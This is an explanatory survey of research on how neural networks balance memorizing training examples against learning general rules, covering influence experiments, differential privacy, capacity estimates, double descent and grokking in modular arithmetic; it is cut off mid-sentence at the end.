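They used the networks they had already trained for this calculation too. They called a training image and a test image strongly linked if the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and its influence on the test image was at least 0.15. Among millions of pairs, some would pass a low threshold by chance, so they repeated the selection on CIFAR-100 with two separate sets of 2,000 networks. About 82% of the pairs in each selection also appeared in the other.

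| Dataset | Strongly linked pairs | Test images involved | Share of test set | Test images linked to only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of the test images in these pairs depend on a single training image. This matters because a learning algorithm cannot tell such a singleton apart from an outlier. MNIST has few pairs, as the theory predicts for a dataset with thousands of similar examples of each digit.

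To measure how much the links contribute to accuracy, Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs (at most 1,015 images, about 2% of the training set) and retrained 100 times. Average accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 linked test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. The removed images had therefore done little for accuracy on the other test images.

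The loss is large for so few images. Networks trained on a random 70% of CIFAR-100, without the other 15,000 images, averaged 72.3% accuracy, a loss of under 4 points. Removing a linked image thus lowered accuracy at least ten times as much, on average, as removing a random one. This comparison somewhat overstates the linked images' importance, because Feldman and Zhang chose them for their effect on this test set. With new test photographs, some linked images would have no partner, and other training images would matter.

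The pairs are stronger evidence than the 0.8-point gap because they show the mechanism. Feldman had to assume the coupling between similar images for deep networks, and here it appears in a standard one. In most of the pairs, a person can see the resemblance.

Pairs with an influence above 0.4 are nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are common in CIFAR-100. Memorization helps with these pairs because of how people collected the images, so the benefit is weak evidence of how well a network will perform on new photographs. But more than 80% of the pairs have lower influence, and most of those show similar but separate scenes.

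The detected links may have only a small total effect on ImageNet accuracy. If every influence were exactly at the threshold of 0.15, the links would account for 2.92% × 0.15, or about 0.4 points. The true figure is higher because many influences exceed the threshold and the method misses weaker ones. For instance, if a test image depends on three similar training images, each has an influence of only about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

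Feldman and Zhang also checked whether memorization happens mainly in a network's last layer, in which case their scores would have taken much less computation. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its earlier layers fixed and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 images then had a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The earlier layers had already placed the memorized images close to others of their class, so the last layer had little left to memorize.

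### The same test on language tasks

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on three language tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and sorting questions and answers into ten topics (Yahoo! Answers). They used gradients to estimate how a model's confidence in a training example's label would change if that example counted slightly less in training, which avoided having to train thousands of models.

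The highest-scoring examples were unusual. In the highest-scoring 10% of negative reviews, about 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% in all negative reviews and 15% in the lowest-scoring 10%. One high-scoring review praises a film's "tremendous promise" before complaining about its clichés. In SNLI, a high-scoring example required the model to treat a keyboard as a piano, and that pair of words occurred only twice in the training data.

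On all three tasks, removing high-scoring examples reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. For SST-2, removing the top 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%, a difference of about 13 of the 1,821 test sentences. The difference may be small partly because the model had already learned a lot of English before Zheng and Jiang trained it on these tasks, so it could work out many unusual examples without memorizing them.

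It is also less clear than with photographs that the removed examples had helped because the model memorized them. A model might learn a general way of handling contrast from reviews that begin with praise and end with a complaint. Removing many such reviews would then leave it with fewer examples from which to learn that rule. Looking for links between individual training and test sentences could have distinguished the two explanations, but Zheng and Jiang did not do this.

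### Combining memorized pieces

In Feldman's account, a memorized example helps only with similar inputs. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, show that it can also help with inputs that resemble nothing in the training data, if the model can combine what it stored from several examples.

Their theorem concerns a linear model, which multiplies each feature of an input by a coefficient and adds up the results. Imagine a pile of receipts that list the items bought and the total, but not the price of each item:

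1. Many receipts contain only common items, such as bread and milk. Together, they determine the prices of all the common items.
2. Another receipt lists bread, milk and saffron. Subtracting the known prices gives the price of saffron, even though saffron appears on no other receipt.
3. A different receipt gives the price of truffles in the same way.
4. The model can now predict the total for a basket of saffron and truffles, although no receipt contained both.

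The second step works only if the model fits the saffron receipt exactly. A model that treats it as an outlier and fits it loosely will get the price of saffron wrong, and therefore the total of every basket that contains saffron. The step also fails if saffron and truffles appear only on the same receipt, because the data then determine only their combined price. Zhou and colleagues therefore assume that feature frequencies fall steeply enough for most examples to contain at most one rare feature. They prove that the model then recovers nearly all the features in its training data, including many that appeared once. If the totals contain random errors with variance σ², the expected squared error on a combination of r such features is proportional to rσ², up to a logarithmic factor.

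They then tested neural networks on a task with the same structure. Each input consisted of three images, mostly handwritten digits, and the network had to output the sum of their values. Ten unfamiliar characters from Omniglot, a collection of the world's alphabets, also had values from 0 to 9, and each appeared in exactly one training example. The test inputs contained two of these characters together, which never happened in training.

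Three of the networks processed each image separately before combining the results. Without restrictions on training, they fitted the training data almost perfectly and had a test loss between 0.14 and 0.18. Zhou and colleagues also trained them with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes it harder to fit exceptions. The training loss rose only slightly, to at most 0.05, but the test loss rose to between 0.64 and 2.87.

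A fourth network mixed the three images together from its first layer. It also fitted the training data, with a loss of 0.002, but its test loss was about 23. It had stored the rare characters in a form it could not reuse in new combinations. Whether memorization helps with new combinations therefore depends on the network's architecture, because the stored pieces have to be separable.

The successful networks resemble a person who does long multiplication with a memorized times table. Each character's value is arbitrary, so the network has to store it, but adding the values is a learned procedure. The test was easier than it could have been because it reused the exact Omniglot images from training, so a network did not have to recognize the same character in someone else's handwriting. Weight decay also changes more than memorization, so the forgotten characters may not be the only reason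 it raised the loss.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that memorization can also hurt, for example when a rare feature is mislabeled or happens to coincide with something irrelevant. Suppose that nearly all training photographs of camels show sand. A network can fit them all by using the sand to classify most of them and memorizing the few camels on grass, without learning what a camel looks like. According to Li and colleagues, memorizing unusual examples also makes a network easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to its input.

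### Networks trained not to memorize

Another kind of experiment is to keep all the training data but make memorization harder. In 2017, Arpit and colleagues found that standard regularization could reduce a network's ability to fit random labels with little effect on its accuracy on real ones, and concluded that learning does not require memorization. Feldman and Zhang reply that the regularized networks still memorized many of the random labels and fitted the real training data almost perfectly. So the experiment did not test what happens when a network stops memorizing.

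*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a stricter test on a version of ImageNet in which some classes were deliberately given few training images. With a strong penalty on memorization, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. For larger classes, accuracy sometimes improved. These results support the idea that memorization matters mainly where data are scarce. But 80 images should be enough to learn something general about a class, so the penalty probably suppressed more than the memorization of singletons.

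The best-studied restriction is differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one training example to a factor of e^ε (in the version used here, except with a very small probability). A smaller ε gives more privacy. The usual training method computes each example's weight update, shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size, adds the updates together and then adds random noise. The noise mostly hides the contribution of a single example, but a pattern shared by thousands of examples is still detectable.

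VaultGemma, a Google model with one billion weights, is the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). Its ε is 2, so one sequence of 1,024 tokens can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 7.4. When given the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, it completed none of them, even approximately, with the next 50. All the earlier non-private Gemma models reproduced some. However, the guarantee covers only single sequences, so the model could still memorize text that recurs in many of them.

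The scores below are percentages, and GPT-2 is a non-private model from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |

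VaultGemma falls furthest behind Gemma 3 on factual questions, where a model most needs to store individual items. But it also does much worse at choosing a plausible continuation, which depends more on general patterns of language. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of privacy, because VaultGemma was trained on the data mixture of the older Gemma 2 models.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested rare facts more directly. They invented facts about fictional places, varied how often each appeared, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 epochs. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per epoch to be learned. With ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per epoch. There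 were only five facts at each frequency, so the thresholds are rough, but stronger privacy clearly made rare facts harder to learn.

The effect was similar with real articles. Fine-tuning a larger model on Wikipedia articles about recent AI products raised the share of correct claims in the articles it wrote from 32.9% to 37.7%. With private training at ε = 8, the share was 31.6%, so the model had gained nothing measurable from the new articles. Its knowledge from earlier, non-private training was intact, which suggests that the noise had blocked new facts without damaging old ones. The private models also spread probability over more candidate words and made more false claims, rather than simply leaving out what they had failed to learn.

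Private training also impairs skills that don't rely on rare facts. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports results for a small Llama model fine-tuned on MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral toward another. Accuracy was 79.5% without privacy and 48.3% with ε = 8, compared with about 33% for guessing. Relaxing the guarantee from ε = 3 to ε = 8 recovered only two points. The accuracy lost under differential privacy is therefore an unreliable measure of the value of memorization, since much of the loss comes from noise that also obscures general patterns.

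There is little sign that private training reduces capability any less than it did in 2025. Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma to be about as capable as non-private models from five years earlier, and argued that better planning of model size, batch size and privacy settings could narrow the gap. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha still presented VaultGemma as the example of private training at production scale. Ramesh and colleagues published tests in September 2026 in which 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims about recent science topics were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2, which predates the articles they used. Non-private models have improved considerably since VaultGemma's release, so the gap between the best private and non-private models has probably grown.

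## How does a network share its capacity between rules and stored examples?

A network of a given size can hold only a limited amount of arbitrary information. Estimates for language models range from about half a bit to four bits per weight. When a dataset exceeds the network's capacity, the network relies more on patterns that many examples share. But rules and stored examples do not always compete for the same space. Some networks can store exceptions with little or no loss of accuracy on the rule.

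### Measuring capacity with random strings

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style language models on strings of random tokens, which have no general pattern to subtract. Every bit that a model saves in encoding the strings is therefore a bit of storage:

stored bits = sum over all training tokens of (log₂ V + log₂ p)

Here V is the number of possible tokens and p is the probability the model gives to the actual token. A model that guesses uniformly at random has p = 1/V for every token, so its total is zero.

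Suppose V is 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and a string of 64 tokens carries 704. A model with a million weights and room for 3.6 million bits can store about 5,100 such strings. If it trains on 1,000 strings, it can store them all (704,000 bits). If it trains on 10,000, it can store only about half of the 7 million bits, and with 100,000 strings only about 5%. The total stays at 3.6 million bits however many more strings are added, and this plateau is the model's capacity.

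The plateau was roughly proportional to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Models with 16-bit weights stored 3.51 bits per weight, and models with 32-bit weights stored 3.83. Doubling the bits used for each weight raised capacity by only 9%, so training made little use of the extra precision.

Other experiments give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a limit of 2 bits per weight for facts such as a country's capital when training included each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it included each fact 100 times. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured about 0.8 bits in very small models. All these figures measure what models stored in particular training runs, so the weights might be able to hold more.

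*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) argues that short training and limited tuning distorted the earlier results. The researchers trained models on up to 49,920 random facts for up to 40,000 passes and searched extensively for the best training settings. The width a network needed to store every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a slightly wider network could store many more facts.

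Their result concerns how wide a network has to be, and it is compatible with a limit on the bits stored per weight. Their main parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which gives each entity its own row of weights and grew along with the dataset. And because a 16-bit weight has only 2¹⁶ possible values, a network of such weights can never hold more than 16 bits of arbitrary information per weight.

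### When the data exceed the capacity

Morris and colleagues then trained models on increasingly large datasets of real text. At first, unintended memorization rose with the amount of data, as it had with random strings. Once the data exceeded the models' capacity, memorization fell and the models began to generalize.

A simple calculation suggests why a network would use more of its capacity for rules as its training set grows. A rule might take 1,000 bits to store and save 2 bits on every document that follows it. With 100 such documents, the rule saves only 200 bits, and a model with spare capacity can store the documents instead. With a million, the rule saves 2 million bits, and a model that cannot store all the documents can lower its training loss much more by storing the rule than by using the same space for individual documents.

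Capacity alone does not decide when a network learns a rule. Song and Ye trained small networks on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. When the numbers run from 0 to 112 and half of the problems are in the training set, storing the answers takes about 43,000 bits. They estimated that about 55,000 weights should be enough to do this. Yet small networks with more than enough capacity to store the answers learned to divide without memorizing them first.

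Their explanation is a race between two processes. They timed how long networks of each size took to fit random labels with the same information content, and found

epochs to memorize ≈ 12 × e^(11.1f)

where f is the share of the network's estimated capacity that the data fill. Memorizing takes about 37 epochs if the data fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 if they fill half. A small network learns the rule before it has time to memorize. A larger one memorizes first and may generalize only much later, which is the delayed jump known as grokking. The first version of the paper by Morris and colleagues said that grokking begins when capacity fills. The abstract of a later version, *How much can language models memorize?*, mentions only generalization.

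### Double descent

Morris and colleagues connect the turning point in their experiments with double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as a model grows. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit all of its training data.

A linear model shows how this happens. If it has exactly as many coefficients as training examples, only one setting of the coefficients fits every example. That setting must also fit every error in the labels, often with huge coefficients that make predictions on new inputs very inaccurate. If there are more coefficients than examples, many settings fit, and gradient descent can find one with small coefficients. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that the pattern occurs in linear models and random forests as well as in neural networks.

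A model can also cross the threshold if its size stays fixed while data is added. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes this case, in which extra examples can make a model worse. The text experiments also keep the model the same size while the dataset grows past its capacity. Morris and colleagues add a way to locate the threshold in bits, by comparing the information in the data with the measured capacity.

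A full network does not have to predict badly, though. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained image classifiers of various widths on photographs with random labels from ten classes. The best prediction for a new photograph is then 10% for each class, which gives a loss of 2.303. Near the threshold, individual networks had an average loss of 8.659, equivalent to giving the actual label a probability of about 0.02%. Cheng and Spiegel also averaged the predictions of many networks sampled with a noisy form of gradient descent. This average had a loss of 2.303 and no peak. The harm came largely from relying on a single network that had fitted the noise and gave high probabilities to wrong labels.

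According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Stopping training early may be one reason. Another is probably that these models train on far more text than they could store, so they are never near the threshold.

### How the reference model affects the result

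The fall in unintended memorization on real text depends on the choice of reference model. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, point out that most measures of memorization involve a similar choice. Their reference is a model trained the same way on the other half of the dataset, so anything a model can learn from either half cancels out.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned small language models on invented job applications, each of which included a portal number for the applicant. A rule that the text never stated determined this number from six details in the application. The models learned the rule within a few epochs and memorized almost nothing when it was a small lookup table. When the rule was a complicated formula, they failed to find it and memorized each applicant's number instead.

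If the reference model had learned the formula, the measured unintended memorization would have been near zero, even though the fine-tuned model had stored the numbers one by one. The reference model that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used had not learned the formula either, so their measure detected the memorized numbers.

### What the estimate implies for a large model

If 3.6 bits per weight also applied to a model with 8 billion weights, its capacity would be

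8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

This is about 0.002 bits per token when spread over 15 trillion tokens of training text. The figure is an extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues trained no model with more than 1.5 billion weights. It also assumes that the model uses its whole capacity to store particular documents, but a real model needs some of that capacity for grammar, arithmetic and everything else it has learned.

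A model can memorize whole books even if it stores little on average, because it can store more about some passages than others. If a good language model needs about 3 bits per token to encode ordinary prose, a novel of 100,000 tokens takes about 300,000 bits, and a thousand such novels would fill about 1% of the capacity. The model could recite all of them while storing almost nothing specific about most other documents.

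Real models store text this unevenly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports that Llama 3 models had memorized about ten times as much of some books as the researchers' worst-case estimates. The researchers could reconstruct one highly memorized book from a single prompt containing some of its text.

Repetition partly explains how a network divides its capacity. *Hubble* (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and other texts into the training data of models with 1 or 8 billion weights. How well a model memorized an inserted text depended on how often it appeared relative to the size of the dataset. A password that appeared once was easier to memorize in a small dataset than in a large one. Models could also forget a text that stopped appearing partway through training. The average number of bits per token is therefore a poor guide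 to the risk for a particular document.

### A model that has to learn both rules and facts

In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study whether storing facts makes a network worse at rules, which counting bits does not show. Their setting is simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a long list of random numbers, and each label is +1 or −1. For most inputs, the label follows a hidden rule: multiply each number by a fixed coefficient, add up the results and take the sign. The remaining inputs, a share ε of the total, are the "facts", and their labels are random.

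The training data don't mark which labels follow the rule and which are random, so during training the facts are indistinguishable from errors in the labels, half of which happen to agree with the rule. Facts differ from errors in how the model is scored. Farné and colleagues test the same trained model on the rule, using new inputs, and on the facts, using the training inputs that had random labels.

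They consider kernel regression, which predicts a label by comparing an input with every training example and adding up weighted similarities. For their purposes, the similarity between two inputs with correlation ρ can take the form

K(ρ) = aρ + bρ²

With 10,000 numbers per input, two unrelated inputs typically have a correlation ρ of about 0.01, so ρ² is only 0.0001. The model finds the rule through the first term, which adds up many such weak correlations. The second term is negligible between different examples but counts in full when an input is compared with itself, because ρ is then 1. This lets the model store each training example's label separately.

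Regularization, with strength λ, penalizes solutions that follow individual labels too closely. A moderate amount improves the rule because it reduces the effect of the random labels. For models trained on squared error, Farné and colleagues derive the best amount for the rule alone, which can be written as

λ + b = a × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

If b already exceeds the right-hand side, the best λ is as close to zero as possible. In the formula, b and λ are interchangeable for learning the rule, since both limit how much any single label influences predictions for new inputs. But a larger b improves recall of the facts by giving each one more private storage, while a larger λ worsens it by pulling the model's answer away from the stored label. If recall counts too, the best choice is to rely on b alone to limit each label's influence and set λ close to zero.

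For example, the right-hand side is 0.94a when ε = 0.1. The table shows what their equations give in this case, with about 2.2 training examples for every number in an input. The ReLU and erf kernels correspond to very wide networks with different activation functions, in which only the last layer is trained.

| Kernel | b/a | Facts recalled wrongly when λ is best for the rule | Error on the rule when all facts are stored |
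|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 24% | cannot store them all |
| Erf | 0.09 | 17% | 22.1% |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 1.3% | 21.2% |
| Best for both | 0.94 | 0% | 20.8% |

The four kernels can learn the rule equally well, each reaching an error of 20.8% with its own best λ, but they differ in recall. The linear model has no separate capacity for storing individual facts, so it can fit a fact only by distorting the rule. The last kernel stores every fact without distorting the rule.

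However, with the hinge loss, another common choice, no kernel reached its best accuracy on the rule while also storing every fact. When some labels are random, the error of kernel regression with squared error falls as one over the square root of the amount of data, whatever the kernel, while the error of the best possible method falls as one over the amount of data. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can learn the rule at the faster rate and still store the facts.

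### The same test on photographs

Kernels compare inputs in a fixed way, whereas deep networks learn their own features. Farné and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by building a similar task from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The model had to learn a rule for telling cats from dogs and memorize a random label for each of 1,228 car photographs.

Fixed kernels showed the same conflict as the theory: the kernel setting that worked best for cats and dogs was not the one that worked best when the model also had to store every car label. Farné and colleagues then trained image networks without regularization, froze all the layers except the last, and refitted the last layer with different values of λ. With two layers of random, untrained features, the model failed to recall many of the car labels at the λ that was best for cats and dogs. Training the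 two layers improved both accuracy on cats and dogs and recall of the car labels. With four trained layers, the version that was most accurate on new cats and dogs still recalled every car label.

This shows that learned features can reduce the conflict, but the task is easier than the theoretical one because a network can separate the facts from the rule by recognizing cars, which look nothing like cats or dogs. In the theoretical model, nothing about an input reveals that its label is random. A closer test would give random labels to some of the cats and dogs.

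Refitting only the last layer may also understate the conflict, because the earlier layers had already trained on the random labels. Feldman and Zhang found that such layers can do most of the memorizing before the last one is fitted. Farné and colleagues did see a similar tendency when they regularized whole networks. They do not attribute the improvement to depth alone, and nobody has yet explained how training produces such features.

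### Why larger models memorize faster

Larger models also need fewer repetitions to memorize something, as *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found for language models trained on Wikipedia text. Extra capacity does not obviously explain this, because it lets a model store more but not necessarily faster. But larger models are better at language, so they have less to memorize in each sentence.

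In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) ruled out that second explanation by training models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, some of which appeared far more often than others. Capacity was again proportional to the number of weights, at 0.5 to 1 bit per weight, and larger models still memorized faster.

Within a single training run, models needed fewer presentations to memorize rarer sequences. In models with 12 layers, a sequence that was ten times rarer needed about a fifth as many. Models reached the rare sequences later in training, so they must have become better at memorizing by then. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that the information stored per step grew at least as fast as the square of the training time. This growth continued for longer in larger models.

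One experiment tested the idea directly by replacing all the sequences with new random ones partway through training. Accuracy fell to chance immediately, since nothing stored about the old sequences could help with the new ones. It then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million weights, memorized some new sequences after a single presentation.

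The models had therefore learned a general way to store sequences, which Nguyen and colleagues call meta-memorization. The researchers trace it partly, in the one-layer models, to the attention heads, which gather information from earlier positions in a sequence. These heads learned to produce a distinctive code for each input sequence, including new ones. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, could then attach the right next bit to the code. Producing the code is a learned procedure by the definition used for skills such as addition, even though its only use here is to store arbitrary content.

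Song and Ye offer a simpler explanation for why larger models memorize faster: the same data fill a smaller share of a larger model's capacity, and a smaller share takes less time to memorize. This could explain some of the difference between models, but not why a single model memorizes new sequences faster after practice, because its size has not changed. Both effects may operate in language models. Nguyen and colleagues used only random sequences, so they could not test whether learning a language at the same time would strengthen or weaken meta-memorization.

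## How do memorizing and rule-following differ inside small networks?

In small networks trained on arithmetic, researchers can find the computation that applies the rule and measure it separately from the stored answers. The two often develop at different times, and in some networks they use different neurons. Other networks store exceptions to the rule as slight changes to the computation that applies it, so damaging that computation also damages the exceptions.

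### The discovery of grokking

Small arithmetic tasks suit this research because the rule is known and researchers can list every possible input. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tasks such as division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 wraps around after 96, so 90 + 10 = 3. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

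In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, the network trained on half of the division table and fitted these examples almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. Its answers on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and became almost perfect only near step 1,000,000. They named this delayed jump grokking.

The delay depended on the amount of data. With large training sets, accuracy on training and test examples rose together. On a task about reordering five objects, the networks needed about a quarter of the table to succeed. Near that minimum, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50%. For the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, no network generalized within the time allowed, even with 95% of the table. A very short rule generates these examples, but the networks did not learn it and memorized the examples instead.

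### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network adds numbers modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After it generalized, at about 10,000 epochs, they reconstructed its method from its weights.

The network turns numbers into angles. In the simplest version of this method, the numbers 0 to 112 sit evenly around a circle, with n placed n/113 of a full turn from 0. Computing 50 + 80 then means adding 159.3° for 50 and 254.9° for 80. The total is 414.2°, which is one full turn plus 54.2°, the position of 17. Dropping the full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113 from 130.

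The network uses five faster versions of this circle, in which n is kn/113 turns and k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. Nanda and colleagues call these the key frequencies. For k = 14, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The embedding, which converts each symbol into a list of numbers, supplies the cosine and sine of each angle. Since 14 × 50 = 700, the number 50 is six full turns plus 22/113 of a turn, or 70.1°. In the same way, 80 is at 328.1°.
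2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these values with the school formulas for adding angles. For the cosine, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786. The sine comes out at 0.619. Together they describe an angle of 38.2°.
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c a score, the cosine of the difference between 38.2° and the angle of c. The angle of 17 is also 38.2°, so 17 gets the highest possible score, 1.
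4. The network adds up the scores from all five frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

With only one frequency, the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. At k = 14, the number 25 is only 3.2° away from 17 and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for 17. But if the five frequencies count equally, 17 totals 5 and 25 totals about 1.4, because the two numbers are far apart on some of the other circles.

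To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any key frequency greatly increased the loss. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the finished network did not need a table of stored sums to be accurate.

### Tracking the rule and the stored answers during training

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure two kinds of loss at earlier stages of training. Restricted loss, computed with only the key frequencies left in the output, shows how well the rule works by itself. Excluded loss, computed on the training examples with the key frequencies removed, shows how well the network can do with stored answers. There is no reason for a table of stored answers to favor five particular frequencies, so removing them should barely affect it.

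| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

A circuit here is a set of connected parts of a network that carry out a computation together. During circuit formation, the network gradually relies less on stored answers and more on the rule. Accuracy doesn't reveal this shift, because training accuracy stays perfect and test accuracy doesn't change for thousands of epochs. Accuracy on new inputs jumps suddenly when the network loses the stored answers, after it has already built most of the rule.

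Nanda and colleagues could identify the key frequencies for these measures only from the finished network, and their method gives no general way to predict when the jump will happen.

### Why weight decay can favor the rule

With weight decay, the penalty on large weights that Nanda and colleagues used, training minimizes

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × sum of squared weights

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain how a penalty on large weights can favor the rule even when the memorized answers already fit the training data perfectly. A network that gets every training example right can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, but that usually takes larger weights, which the penalty discourages. Training therefore strengthens the circuit that produces the most confidence for a given size of weights, which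 they call the more efficient circuit.

Suppose that, at a given level of confidence, each stored answer adds 0.1 to the sum of squared weights, while the rule adds 200 however many examples there are. Storing 1,000 answers then adds 100, half as much as the rule, but storing 5,000 adds 500. The two are equal at 2,000 answers, which is the critical dataset size. Above it, weight decay favors the rule. If the rule takes longer to learn, the network still memorizes first and moves to the rule later, which is called grokking.

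The theory predicts that a network that has learned the rule should lose it if training continues on fewer examples than the critical number, even if those examples all follow the rule. With so few examples, storing them becomes more efficient than using the rule. Varma and colleagues observed this loss and called it ungrokking. With close to the critical number of examples, they also found a network that improved late but reached only 83% accuracy on new inputs.

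Researchers disagree about how much weight decay matters. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never generalized without some form of regularization. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, and *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports a network that learned modular addition without weight decay after training on 80% of the addition table. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), transformers without weight decay generalized slowly after a long period of overfitting, while those with it generalized within 6,000 steps. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) calls weight decay the dominant factor but finds that only a narrow range of strengths works well.

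In the online discussion *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, Kaarel and Dmitry agree that efficient circuits explain much of what happens in modular addition. Dmitry calls it a myth that such networks need explicit regularization, and suggests that starting with small weights can have a similar effect. They disagree partly about the word "grokking", which Dmitry uses for any sudden improvement on new inputs, whether or not the network memorized first. The delay between memorizing and generalizing seems to depend heavily on the training setup. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) linked this delay to the overall size of the weights. They produced it on image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks.

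The newest evidence supports the idea that weight decay helps remove what the network doesn't need. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares ordinary training with other rules for updating weights. Networks trained with some of these rules fitted the training sums but still got almost every new sum wrong after 15,000 epochs. The failed networks kept more weight in directions that didn't affect their training answers, and this amount separated failures from successes in all nine setups.

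### A race that depends on model size

Efficiency helps explain which solution a network ends up with, but the one it finds first depends on whether it learns the rule or memorizes faster. Song and Ye measured this for modular division and found that small networks learn the rule before they can memorize, while larger ones memorize first. The time to generalize is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% accuracy on new problems.

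The smallest networks learned neither the training examples nor the rule. For at least several of the primes tested, the smallest network that succeeded had slightly fewer weights than Song and Ye estimated it would need to store the answers.

Larger networks both memorize and generalize in fewer epochs, but the time to memorize falls faster at first. For division modulo 113, the formulas that Song and Ye fitted to their results give a network with 200,000 weights about 210 epochs to memorize and 120 to generalize, so the rule wins. With 500,000 weights, the figures are about 16 and 45, and memorization wins. (The formula for memorization time quoted earlier gives 41 epochs instead of 16, which leaves the order the same.)

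Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times crossed was a very good predictor of how the primes ranked by the size at which grokking began (rank correlation 0.988), but grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted. One likely source of error is that a network may memorize while it learns division, so the measured time to generalize is not purely the time to learn the rule.

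The fitted formulas also predict that above a prime of about 168, no network size will produce memorization first in every run. A larger prime means a much larger table to store, while the rule takes no more epochs to learn. The prediction was roughly right. Five cases at 173, 181 and 191 still showed a delay in all ten runs, but none of the tested sizes did at 193, 197 or 199. If the pattern holds for other tasks, more data from the same rule can prevent early memorization, even in a network with room to memorize.

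### Can a network keep wrong answers and the rule?

In ordinary grokking, the stored answers and the rule agree on every training example, so the network can drop the stored answers without losing training accuracy. It can't do this when some training answers are wrong, because the rule doesn't produce them. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained networks on half of a modular-addition table and replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without regularization, the networks reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still added new pairs almost perfectly.

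To see which neurons did what, they measured how strongly each neuron's weights concentrate on a single frequency:

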